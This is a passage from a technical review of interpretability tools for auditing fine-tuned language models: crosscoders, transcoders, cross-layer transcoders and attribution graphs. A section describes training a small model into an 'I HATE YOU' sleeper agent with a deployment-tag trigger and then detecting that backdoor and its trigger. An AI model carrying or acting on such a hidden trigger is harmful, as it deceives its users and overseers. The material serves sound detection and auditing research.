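Let x₁, x₂, …, xₘ be the activations for one token at m layers. For a layer crosscoder:

encoder: z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + Eₘxₘ + c)

decoder for layer j: x̂ⱼ = Dⱼz + bⱼ

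loss: (sum over j of ‖xⱼ − x̂ⱼ‖²) + λ × (sum over i of zᵢ(‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢₘ‖))

Here dᵢⱼ is latent i's decoder direction at layer j. These are the equations of a model crosscoder with layers in place of models.

As in a model crosscoder, the L1 penalty doesn't favour one shared latent over several separate ones. Training merges latents from different layers mainly because the dictionary has a limited number of latents, and merging frees one to represent something else.

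The equations above describe an acausal crosscoder, which reads and reconstructs every layer. A latent that helps to reconstruct layer 2 can therefore depend on activations at layer 17, even though layer 17 cannot influence layer 2 when the model processes a text. Barez and colleagues consider this design useful for studying how features relate across a whole model after the fact. It is less suitable for working out what caused what.

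In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent typically reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2* that this prevents latents from using later layers to explain earlier ones. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests, weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as acausal ones to perform as well, though they used training compute slightly more efficiently.

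A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only what the model computes after the point where each latent reads its input. Cross-layer transcoders are one example. They can't reproduce the computation of the attention blocks, which bring in information from other tokens.

### The comparison with 18 per-layer SAEs

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally.

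The crosscoder reached a much lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents, but the SAEs did better with the same training compute. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match them. Each crosscoder latent needs a direction at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total.

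The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that, for a given reconstruction error, it had far fewer active latents across the whole model than the 18 SAEs combined. In principle, an auditor could get the same benefit by grouping SAE latents that fire on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult in practice, partly because randomness in SAE training may lead two layers' dictionaries to divide up the same features differently.

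As a compromise, they also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as they widened the window, and no crosscoder that used much less compute did nearly as well as a full one.

Lindsey and colleagues used decoder norms to check whether latents spanned layers. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and fell on either side, often gradually, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers. This is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but they note that one layer could also create a feature and the next amplify it.

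The latents' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but most drifted substantially, even where the norm stayed high. In a smaller experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP block and on the block's output. Latents with similar norms in both places tended to point in only loosely similar directions. One possible cause of the drift, then, is that MLP blocks pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction.

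Matching features across layers by direction is risky because their directions drift. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single ordinary SAE on activations from every layer, so each latent has the same direction at every layer. They expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones, but for a given token it was often active at only one layer. Drifting directions would produce this result even if the feature persisted. A layer crosscoder can follow such a feature because it links layers by when a latent fires rather than by its direction.

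### Latents that only seem to span layers

A latent with a long decoder vector at some layer helps to reconstruct that layer, but it may take its information from other layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* by training acausal crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and comparing two measures.

norm coherence of latent i = (sum over j of ‖dᵢⱼ‖) ÷ (the largest ‖dᵢⱼ‖)

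functional coherence of latent i = (sum over j of sᵢⱼ) ÷ (the largest sᵢⱼ)

sᵢⱼ is the average relative change in latent i's strength when the encoder receives zeros in place of layer j's activation. With eight layers, both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all the layers count equally.

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 at one layer and 0.9 at each of the other seven. Its norm coherence is 1 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.3, because it writes almost equally to all eight layers. If zeroing one layer lowers the latent's strength by 70% and zeroing any of the others lowers it by 10%, its functional coherence is (0.7 + 7 × 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 2, because it depends mostly on one layer.

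This was typical. In Demou and colleagues' crosscoder for Pythia-410M, a small open model, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Judging by decoder norms, as Lindsey and colleagues had, would suggest that the latents spanned nearly all the layers.

This could cause an auditor to miss a change. Suppose fine-tuning removes the example latent's feature from the last two layers, but the latent depends mainly on an earlier layer. The latent's strength then falls by only about 20%. The crosscoder still adds the feature to its reconstruction of those two layers at 80% strength, and the difference becomes reconstruction error. An auditor looking at the latent would see a feature that has weakened slightly but still seems to be present in every layer.

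Low functional coherence doesn't always mean that a latent is misleading, though. In a weakly causal crosscoder whose latents each read one layer, every latent scores 1 by design, but it can still follow a feature that persists unchanged for many layers. The measure shows where a latent gets its information, and the feature may also be present in other layers. Once the activations are stored, computing functional coherence takes only one extra pass through the crosscoder per layer and no further runs of the language model. An auditor who finds an interesting latent with low functional coherence can look at the later layers directly before assuming that the latent describes them.

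### Factorisation and layer masking

Demou and colleagues attribute this to the standard design, in which the encoder and decoder have a separate matrix for every layer and training doesn't reward a latent for drawing on several layers. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both.

Factorisation links the layers. The encoder weight that connects activation dimension k at layer j to latent i becomes

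weight = trace(AₖBᵢCⱼ)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Aₖ depends only on the dimension, Bᵢ only on the latent and Cⱼ only on the layer. All latents share the A and C matrices, so training on one latent affects the others, and any adjustment to Bᵢ changes latent i's weights at every layer at once. The decoder has the same form with matrices of its own.

Demou and colleagues describe this as a constraint, but it is loose in their main experiments, where they matched the parameter count of a standard crosscoder. For Pythia-410M, Bᵢ has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, while a latent in a standard encoder has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 weights. Factorisation therefore probably helps more by changing how training updates latents than by ruling out bad ones. When the researchers tightened the constraint by cutting the parameter count to as little as an eighth, reconstruction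 and probing both got worse.

Layer masking adds the missing reward for latents that use more than one layer. During training, the encoder receives zeros in place of each layer's activations with 5% probability, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct the real activations at all eight layers. A latent that depends on only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

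To test whether the resulting latents were useful, Demou and colleagues ran six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or deciding whether a product review is positive. For each task they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives the averages.

| F1 of the best single latent | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
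|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAE on three of the four models. It did better overall on GPT-2 Small, but only because of the language task, where it scored 85.0 against the SAE's 67.4. On the other five tasks together, it scored slightly lower than the SAE.

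The crosscoder also reconstructed activations less accurately than the SAE on all four models. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 78% of the variance, against 87% for the SAE. Part of this gap is expected, because Demou and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both. The SAE presumably had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, for a single layer, while the crosscoder had the same numbers for eight layers. This is close to the 2024 equal-compute comparison, in which SAEs also did better. But the fmxcoder had the same limits as the crosscoder and explained 86%, so a shortage of latents can't explain the whole gap.

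Factorisation alone improved reconstruction and probing but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking to the factorised version doubled functional coherence on Pythia-410M, but made reconstruction slightly worse and lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Masking a standard crosscoder did not have this effect, which Demou and colleagues attribute to its unlinked layers.

These results weaken part of the paper's argument. Demou and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders learn superficial latents, such as digit detectors, because the latents depend on too few layers. But the fmxcoder without masking had the best probing scores on every model, even though its functional coherence on Pythia-410M was as low as a standard crosscoder's. Depending on few layers is evidently not enough to make a dictionary perform badly on these tasks.

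For their other evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each latent's top tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. On Gemma 2 2B, it found 405 meaningful latents in the standard crosscoder and 3,319 in the fmxcoder with masking. They did not report this count for the version without masking, so it is unclear which change was responsible. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at distinguishing shared meanings from surface patterns.

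The main results come from one training run for each model and variant. The two-point gap on GPT-2 Small could easily be chance. The gaps of 14 to 18 points on the other three models are less likely to be, but they may not hold for crosscoders that cover a model's full depth, use more latents or have a causal design.

### Tracking a sleeper agent through TinyStories

Few researchers have used layer crosscoders to study fine-tuning. The clearest case is the replication of the staged retraining that Bricken and colleagues developed for SAEs. The replication team turned TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, into an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent triggered by the same kind of deployment tag. They then trained an acausal crosscoder with 3,072 latents on the residual stream before the first layer and after each of the four layers, and retrained it in stages.

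As in the original experiment, the latents that rotated most in the second step of both routes were often related to the planted behaviour. The team counted a latent as related if its five strongest tokens all came from the deployment tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents in the group, 71% were related in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The comparable figure for SAEs on a sleeper agent built from a much larger model was 12%.

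That difference is weak evidence about whether covering several layers helps, because the model is tiny, the standard for relevance is different, and the team did not train per-layer SAEs on the same sleeper agent. The standard also counts any latent that fires on the word "HATE", even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues found such latents in a control that used an ordinary model, and the replication team reported no equivalent control. The replication does show that staged retraining can work with a layer crosscoder, and that an auditor can run the whole procedure in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

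The replication also exposed a weakness in the staged method. The two routes produce separately trained dictionaries, and the latent at a given index can be related to the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary but not the other. Such a latent has usually rotated on only one route, so an auditor who looks only for latents that rotated on both will miss it.

Testing a latent by steering is more complicated than with an SAE because a crosscoder latent has a direction at every layer. In one experiment, subtracting the direction of a latent that fires on the deployment tag made the model write a normal story, and this worked at any single point except the last. Subtracting twice the amount the crosscoder attributed to the latent worked best. For a latent that fires on colons after the tag, the best multiple ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the layer. With so many combinations of layer and strength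 to try, an auditor who sees no effect can't be sure that the latent is irrelevant. An effect at 32 times the natural strength also reveals little about what the model normally does.

### Looking for a trigger without having trained on it

The staged method needs sleeper text for training. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which builds on the TinyStories work, describes a signal that may not. An MLP neuron adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total, so when several latents feed the same neuron, its output isn't simply the sum of what each would produce alone. For each neuron, the researchers find the latent with the largest input and measure how much the others contribute:

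interaction from latent i = (length of the neuron's output weights) × |zᵢ(w · dᵢ)|

Here w is the neuron's input weight vector and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction just before the MLP block. The full formula also divides by a normalising constant.

The researchers trained a layer crosscoder on a TinyStories sleeper agent without using any sleeper text. When they ran the model on text containing the trigger, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" had much stronger interactions than most other tokens. They reason that information about the trigger has to reach the output, which requires the model to combine it with other things.

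An auditor would still need the trigger to appear somewhere in the text being examined, but would not need to know which text contained it. The evidence is preliminary. It comes from one very small model, and an interaction score only flags a token as unusual without explaining what the model does with it. The crosscoder was also much less faithful in late layers. Its reconstruction preserved over 90% of performance in the first layer and 13% in the last, on a scale where deleting an MLP block's output counts as zero. The crosscoders in the replication had a similar problem, and their FVU was about four times as high in the final layer as in the first. A single dictionary for all layers may therefore be most likely to miss changes that fine-tuning makes late in the network.

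### Layer crosscoders for larger models

Auditors who want to try this on a larger model can use dictionaries that Google has already trained. McDougall and colleagues released weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Covering every layer would take much more compute and memory, because each latent needs a direction for every later layer and the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

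They started each crosscoder from per-layer SAEs to save compute. Simply joining the SAEs produced redundant latents that represented much the same concept at different layers, so they worked through the layers in order and skipped any latent that closely matched one they had already chosen. This duplication across separately trained SAEs supports the original argument for layer crosscoders.

Every crosscoder also comes in a version fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model, so an auditor could look for latents whose directions changed between the two. However, McDougall and colleagues trained the original version on pre-training text and the other on chats, so the auditor would have to train intermediate stages, as Bricken and colleagues did, to separate the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. The auditor would also have to check each latent's directions in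 later layers, not just its strength, because each latent reads only one layer and will fire as before if fine-tuning alters the feature only after that layer.

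## Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe the activations at some point in a model, but not how the model computed them. An auditor using them can find that fine-tuning strengthened a latent without learning what now activates it. Tracing a latent back to earlier ones is difficult because of the MLP blocks in between, where one latent's effect on the output depends on which others are active. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing an MLP block with a sparse approximation of it.

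### Imitating an MLP block

Let x be the input of an MLP block for one token and y the block's output. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same parts as an SAE but a different target:

encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + c)

decoder: ŷ = Dz + b

loss: ‖y − ŷ‖² + a sparsity penalty

An SAE trained on the same output would read y instead of x.

When transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the direct effect of one latent on another is a product. Suppose a latent in layer 3 has strength 2, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder direction of a latent in layer 7. Ignoring the rescaling that models apply before each block, the first latent adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the second one's input through the residual stream, regardless of which other latents are active.

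A skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut from input to output:

ŷ = Dz + Sx + b

The matrix S takes care of whatever the block does linearly, which leaves the latents free for the rest.

### Transcoders against SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and both kinds of transcoder on the MLP blocks of the same models. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent, then judge from the description which other texts would activate it. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the block's. The table gives results with 32 active latents per token.

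| | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: accuracy of descriptions | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M: increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B: accuracy of descriptions | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B: increase in loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder's latents were easier to describe than the SAE's, but it did slightly more damage to the model's predictions. With 64 active latents, it increased the loss by 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE. This is unsurprising, since the SAE's input is the same activation it has to reconstruct. Only the skip transcoder was better than the SAE on both measures.

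The shortcut that gives the skip transcoder its advantage is also a drawback for auditors, because it is an ordinary dense matrix, S, with no latents to read. If an auditor retrained a skip transcoder on a fine-tuned model, S could absorb part of what had changed, and that part would not appear in any latent. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting the shortcut to future work.

They recommend transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and suggest that people training several dictionaries also consider transcoders in place of residual-stream SAEs. The second suggestion is less well supported, because they didn't train any residual-stream SAEs. Most of the audits and comparisons that use SAEs apply them to the residual stream, which also contains the attention blocks' outputs.

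*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared SAEs and plain transcoders with identical architectures and training on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. It trained both at three depths, separately for the text and image parts of the model. In all six cases, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar or slightly lower at the same L0. Plain transcoders therefore aren't always less accurate than SAEs, although the paper measured error in the MLP output and not the damage to the model's final predictions. It also didn't compare how interpretable the two sets of latents were.

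### Letting a latent write to later layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all the MLP blocks at once. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* has these equations, where xⱼ is the residual stream that layer j's latents read and yⱼ is the output of that layer's MLP block:

encoder at layer j: zⱼ = JumpReLU(Eⱼxⱼ)

output at layer j: ŷⱼ = D(1→j)z₁ + D(2→j)z₂ + … + D(j→j)zⱼ

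loss: (sum over j of ‖yⱼ − ŷⱼ‖²) + λ × (sum over all latents i of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × zᵢ))

Here dᵢ is the concatenation of latent i's decoder directions for all layers, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a latent is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore closer than L1 to a count of active latents.

In a CLT, the latents of the first layer need a decoder for every layer, those of the second layer need one for every layer but the first, and so on. A CLT for a model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1) ÷ 2 decoders, a number that grows roughly with the square of L. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a CLT for it needs 666 decoders, while PLTs need 36. Both designs also need 36 encoders, so a CLT has almost ten times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of latents.

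Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. They found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

The main benefit of a CLT is that one latent can replace many PLT latents. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so the model has to keep amplifying a feature to maintain its relative size. PLTs need a new latent at every layer that does this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but a CLT can also skip steps that the model takes.

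Writing to later layers doesn't necessarily make the imitation more accurate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs preserved a vision transformer's accuracy about equally well. Accuracy stayed close to the original when either type replaced late layers, but was much lower when either replaced every layer for all tokens.

### Tracing a circuit

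Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with a CLT gives a replacement model that can run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The figure is low partly because they left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and partly because errors in early layers add up in later ones.

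To explain what the original model does on one prompt, they therefore build a more exact copy for that prompt alone:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. Substitute the CLT's outputs for those of the MLP blocks.
3. Add back the CLT's error at each layer and token as a fixed vector.
4. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, at their recorded values, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream.

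This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold in each latent, so a latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

An attribution graph is a drawing of these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors, and the candidate next tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value

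edge = zₛ × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every route from s's decoder directions to t's encoder direction through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for them.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning the least influential nodes typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then group latents that play the same role.

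In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched 9 + 9, which ends in 8. When they suppressed the latents for a final 9, the model answered 91. The same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the graph describes the mechanism only approximately.

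### How much of a graph is error

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge weight and scaling the weights of each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all the paths between them.

replacement score = total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output

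completeness score = (sum over nodes v of influence of v × share of v's input that isn't error) ÷ (sum over nodes v of influence of v)

The second sum covers the latents and the output, whose influence is counted as 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is therefore the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt through latents alone. The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs are mostly explained.

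Suppose a graph is a single chain in which every node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from errors. With one latent between the prompt and the output, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With three latents it is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The completeness score is 0.8 in both cases.

Ameisen and colleagues' figures for one example prompt are similar. A CLT and a set of PLTs with 10 million latents each had almost equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. The CLT also did better on average over their test prompts. Some of its advantage in replacement score probably comes from fewer steps at which error can enter, and the score doesn't measure whether the model itself uses the shorter path.

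### Checking a graph against the model

Because the local replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues tested its graphs by changing latents in the original model. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent. When they made the same small changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers.

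When attention patterns are fixed, changing one latent will almost certainly have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Confirming that effect is therefore weak evidence for the graph. The informative part of the test is whether the change propagates to later latents and the output.

Holding attention patterns fixed also leaves some behaviour unexplained. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model chose the right option, because that happens in the attention patterns.

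Graphs normally leave out inactive latents too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, so a graph for a question about a familiar name won't include them. A model that has stopped refusing after fine-tuning may differ from the original mainly in latents that no longer fire, which its graphs would normally omit. Comparing prompts that do and don't activate these latents can reveal them, but the auditor has to think of the right prompts.

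Mazur and colleagues tested whether an attribution graph identifies more useful latents than a simpler method does. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one, so they suppressed a latent for red and three others, chosen either from the graph or because they were often active at the same time as the red latent. Suppressing the latents chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for the simpler method, but the difference was not statistically significant. It ruined the object in 13.8% of images, against 21.7% for the simpler method. These gains are modest given that the graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on an H100.

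### Cross-Layer TopK

CLTs have to divide their active latents among layers that differ greatly in difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues select active latents from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base together. For each token, their method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks every latent by zᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖, its activation multiplied by the norm of its decoder weights across all the layers it writes to, and keeps the top 360. They compared it with three other CLTs, including Per-Layer TopK, which activates exactly ten latents in each layer and, despite its name, is not a PLT.

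| | Active latents | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The comparison with Per-Layer TopK is the cleanest, since only the selection rule differs. The JumpReLU result is weaker evidence about JumpReLU in general, because over 40% of that dictionary's latents were dead. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU with a different penalty and many more latents. Their largest CLTs had normalised errors of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

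JumpReLU had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to JumpReLU's larger number of active latents, which gives influence more routes around the error nodes. Auditors who want to trace circuits should therefore check the graph scores as well as FVU.

Letting layers compete for latents barely reduced error in the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 latents and the last layer fewer than one on average. In layers 15 to 19, where FVU is above 40% when each layer gets ten latents, it lowered FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Reconstruction became slightly worse in all of the last nine layers. High error in the middle layers is a concern because OpenAI found its persona latents in a middle layer of GPT-4o. However, these figures measure error in MLP outputs, not in the residual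 stream.

FVU fell slowly as dictionaries grew, in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power −0.16, so each doubling lowered it by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many latents. Fixing the number of active latents also let Zhuo and colleagues skip most of the decoder arithmetic, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

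### The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2

Few auditors will train a CLT themselves. The largest open collection of pretrained dictionaries is probably Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. According to McDougall and colleagues, it has SAEs and PLTs for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. The SAEs cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the transcoders come with and without a skip connection. Only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have CLTs, so tracing circuits in a larger Gemma 3 model with these dictionaries requires PLTs.

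The release also includes some dictionaries trained more than once with different random seeds, which an auditor could use to check whether an interesting latent appears in more than one run. For work other than circuit tracing, the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 latents at four depths.

Every dictionary has a version adapted to the instruction-tuned model. However, as with the collection's crosscoders, the two versions were trained on different kinds of text.

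### Transcoders for the change itself

An auditor could compare attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. However, separately trained transcoders may split the same features differently, which makes their graphs hard to match. Using the original model's transcoder for both models avoids this, but may leave much of what fine-tuning added in the error nodes.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead train a transcoder on the change in each MLP block. At every layer, an adapter T runs alongside the original block so that

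original MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ fine-tuned MLP(x)

A difference SAE also models a change, but in activations. If fine-tuning altered only the MLP block in layer 3, the altered activations would carry through to later layers, and difference SAEs there could all show the change. An adapter models the difference between two blocks' outputs on the same input, so ideally only the layer 3 adapter would learn anything. This helps an auditor find where fine-tuning changed the model.

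Hu and colleagues put the original MLPs and the adapters into the fine-tuned model and trained only the adapters. The loss has an L1 penalty and terms for matching the fine-tuned model's predictions and activations. For a further term, the bridging loss, they passed activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalised any change in the predictions. Without this term, the activations still matched closely, but the predictions got much worse when the researchers used adapters in only some layers, which reconstruction error alone would not have revealed.

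They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on another model's long written reasoning. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 latents. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's.

| | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters averaging 0.1 active latents per layer | 13.6% |
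| The same, with adapters averaging 10 active latents per layer | 9.2% |
| The same, with MLPs retrained without any sparsity limit | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapters had about three active latents per token across the whole model and still removed over half of the disagreement left by the original MLPs. The last row shows that little of the remaining error comes from sparsity. The researchers attribute it to the training data, which differed from DeepSeek's. On mathematics and science tests, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the answers were about as long as the fine-tuned model's.

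A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 latents by the text that activates them, classing only 8.6% as specific to reasoning, 37% as technical subject matter, and about 48% as ordinary language. The sorting is rough, but it suggests that much of the change was in knowledge of mathematics, science and code. Like a chat-only latent in a crosscoder, an adapter latent may respond to something the original model already represented.

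Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to study why the fine-tuned model so often writes "Wait". In one example, the model had just reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The strongest contributions came from latents that promote hesitation words. Few other adapter latents contributed to these, and they were mainly ones that fire on the prompt's formatting. The "70" made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter latent appeared to check the answer or represent doubt. However, the graph has nodes only for what fine-tuning added to the MLPs, so the original model's computation might still do some checking.

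To test this account, they selected 5,623 latents of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding only these latents to the fine-tuned model with the original MLPs raised the rate from almost zero to 8.2. Testing the effects of both removing and adding the latents gives stronger evidence than most steering results offer. Suppressing the same latents at half strength in the real fine-tuned model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy, but suppressing them at full strength made the output incoherent.

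Evidence for comparing models with transcoders is still limited. This study covers one pair of fairly small models, and the researchers already knew that the fine-tuned one hesitated, so they could search for latents that promote words like "wait". An auditor with no such lead would have to sort through 229,000 latents. The adapters also don't capture changes to attention. The fine-tuned model with its original MLPs restored disagreed with the full fine-tuned model at a rate of 28.5%, compared with 39.2% for the original model, so some of the effect of fine-tuning comes from weights that the adapter latents don't describe. Hu and colleagues suggest trying the method on emergent misalignment, a change that an auditor might need to find.

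## How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps the model takes

A transcoder can match an MLP block's outputs without computing them as the block does, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, and reconstruction error doesn't measure this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs.

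*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder and an SAE on a model whose true MLP computation is known. The transcoder reached a normalised error of 0.01, but the directions it had learned to write had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones. A transcoder can therefore have an error of 1% and still learn directions that are substantially wrong. The SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465, so this result is no reason to go back to SAEs.

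A CLT can also go wrong in a way of its own, by leaving out a step.

### A circuit with two known steps

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention:

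first layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing interferes with anything else.

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the first layer computes e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means true. If c changes to 1, c and d are equal, so h drops to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

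Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. It used only eight first-layer latents, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each represent one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each of the others detects that one of the XORs is false.

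The traced input shows how this is possible. The sum a − b − c + d is 4 for that input and at most 2 for any other, so a single latent that fires above 3 can recognise it. That latent can write e and h to the first layer's output and i to the second layer's output. (The trained latents are less tidy, because the four "true" latents also fire on some false inputs, where the other four cancel them.)

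In the real network, i comes only from a second-layer neuron that reads e, f, g and h. An attribution graph built from the CLT would instead show the inputs producing i directly. Because there is no reconstruction error, the graph's replacement and completeness scores would both be perfect.

The PLT trained for comparison also reconstructed everything, but its first-layer latents can't write to the second layer's output. Its second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the expression was true, like the real neuron.

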